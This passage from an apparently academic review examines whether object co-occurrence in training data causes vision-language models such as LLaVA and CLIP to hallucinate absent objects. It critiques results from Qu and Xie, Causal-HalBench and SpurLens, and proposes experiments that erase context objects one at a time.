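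Another weakness of counting pairs is that common objects often appear together simply because they are common. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) treats an object's overall frequency as a separate source of false reports. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, therefore used pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure behind HalluScope, which adjusts for how common each word is. They counted words in the captions of the 400 million images in LAION-400M. They then built a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B around a CLIP encoder trained on that dataset, so they knew what the encoder had learned from.

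On yes-or-no questions from VQA v2 whose correct answer was yes, this model answered yes more often when the words in the question had a higher PMI, with a correlation of 0.77. Qu and Xie conclude that it tends to say yes to familiar combinations regardless of the image. Their data can't establish that, because yes was the correct answer to every question. The model may recognise familiar combinations better. Questions whose correct answer is no would show whether it also reports familiar combinations when they are absent. The wording of the questions could also have prompted the answer through a language prior.

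Qu and Xie also pasted a small picture of another object into ImageNet photographs. CLIP's accuracy on the main object was 10 points lower for the least related pairs than for the most related ones. After they trained CLIP further on photographs edited this way, the gap shrank to 1 point on new ones. But the training barely changed the link between PMI and accuracy on a separate set of generated images, so it may have taught CLIP to ignore pasted objects without weakening its associations in general.

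This change to training data had a measured effect on context, but CLIP had to name an object that was present, so its errors were misses rather than false reports. The most direct test of the claim about false reports would be to train two copies of a vision-language model on the same number of keyboards and monitors. The two objects would usually appear together in one copy's data, and no more often than chance in the other's. If co-occurrence in training causes the false reports, the first copy should report keyboards erased from beside monitors more often than the second.

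Training on edited images gives more direct evidence about false reports, but most of the improvement in *HII-DPO* occurred even when the researchers masked objects at random.

### One object or the whole scene

Causal-HalBench comes closest to varying a single context object. For example, it asks about an absent mouse, which often appears with a keyboard, before and after a pizza replaces the keyboard. Comparing the answers measures the effect of context from the crossed design, with the keyboard as the context object.

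That effect was under 3 points for seven of the nine models, and about 1 point for LLaVA-NeXT-8B. On its face, this is evidence against the claim that co-occurrence causes the false reports.

The rest of the scene may still prompt the false report, because the edited picture keeps the monitor, the desk and the office chair, all of which make a mouse likely. Suppose a model reports a mouse whenever it detects at least one of these objects or a keyboard. Replacing the keyboard would then change none of its answers, even though its false reports would depend entirely on context.

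The *SpurLens* results fit this reply. *SpurLens* tested a different version of LLaVA-NeXT (also called LLaVA-1.6) from the one in Causal-HalBench. Its rate of false reports was 19 points higher in photographs with a strong cue than in those without. *SpurLens* compares whole scenes, while Causal-HalBench changes one object and keeps the rest of the scene. *SpurLens* also keeps the most effective cue it finds, which widens the difference between the two results.

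But under this reply, no result from a single replacement could count against co-occurrence, because a large drop would be evidence for it and a small drop would only mean that other cues remain. The reply also changes the explanation from "the keyboard led the model to report a mouse" to "the office led the model to report a mouse". That is still co-occurrence, between an object and a type of scene, but it is a weaker claim about any particular pair of objects.

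Erasing the context objects one at a time would test the reply. A tester could start with a picture of a desk that has no mouse, then remove the keyboard, the monitor and the chair in turn, asking about the mouse each time. A second set of pictures would get sham edits of the same total size. If context causes the false reports, they should become less frequent as objects are removed, and drop more than in the pictures with sham edits. If the model reports a mouse on the bare desk as often as it did in the full office, the cause must be something else.
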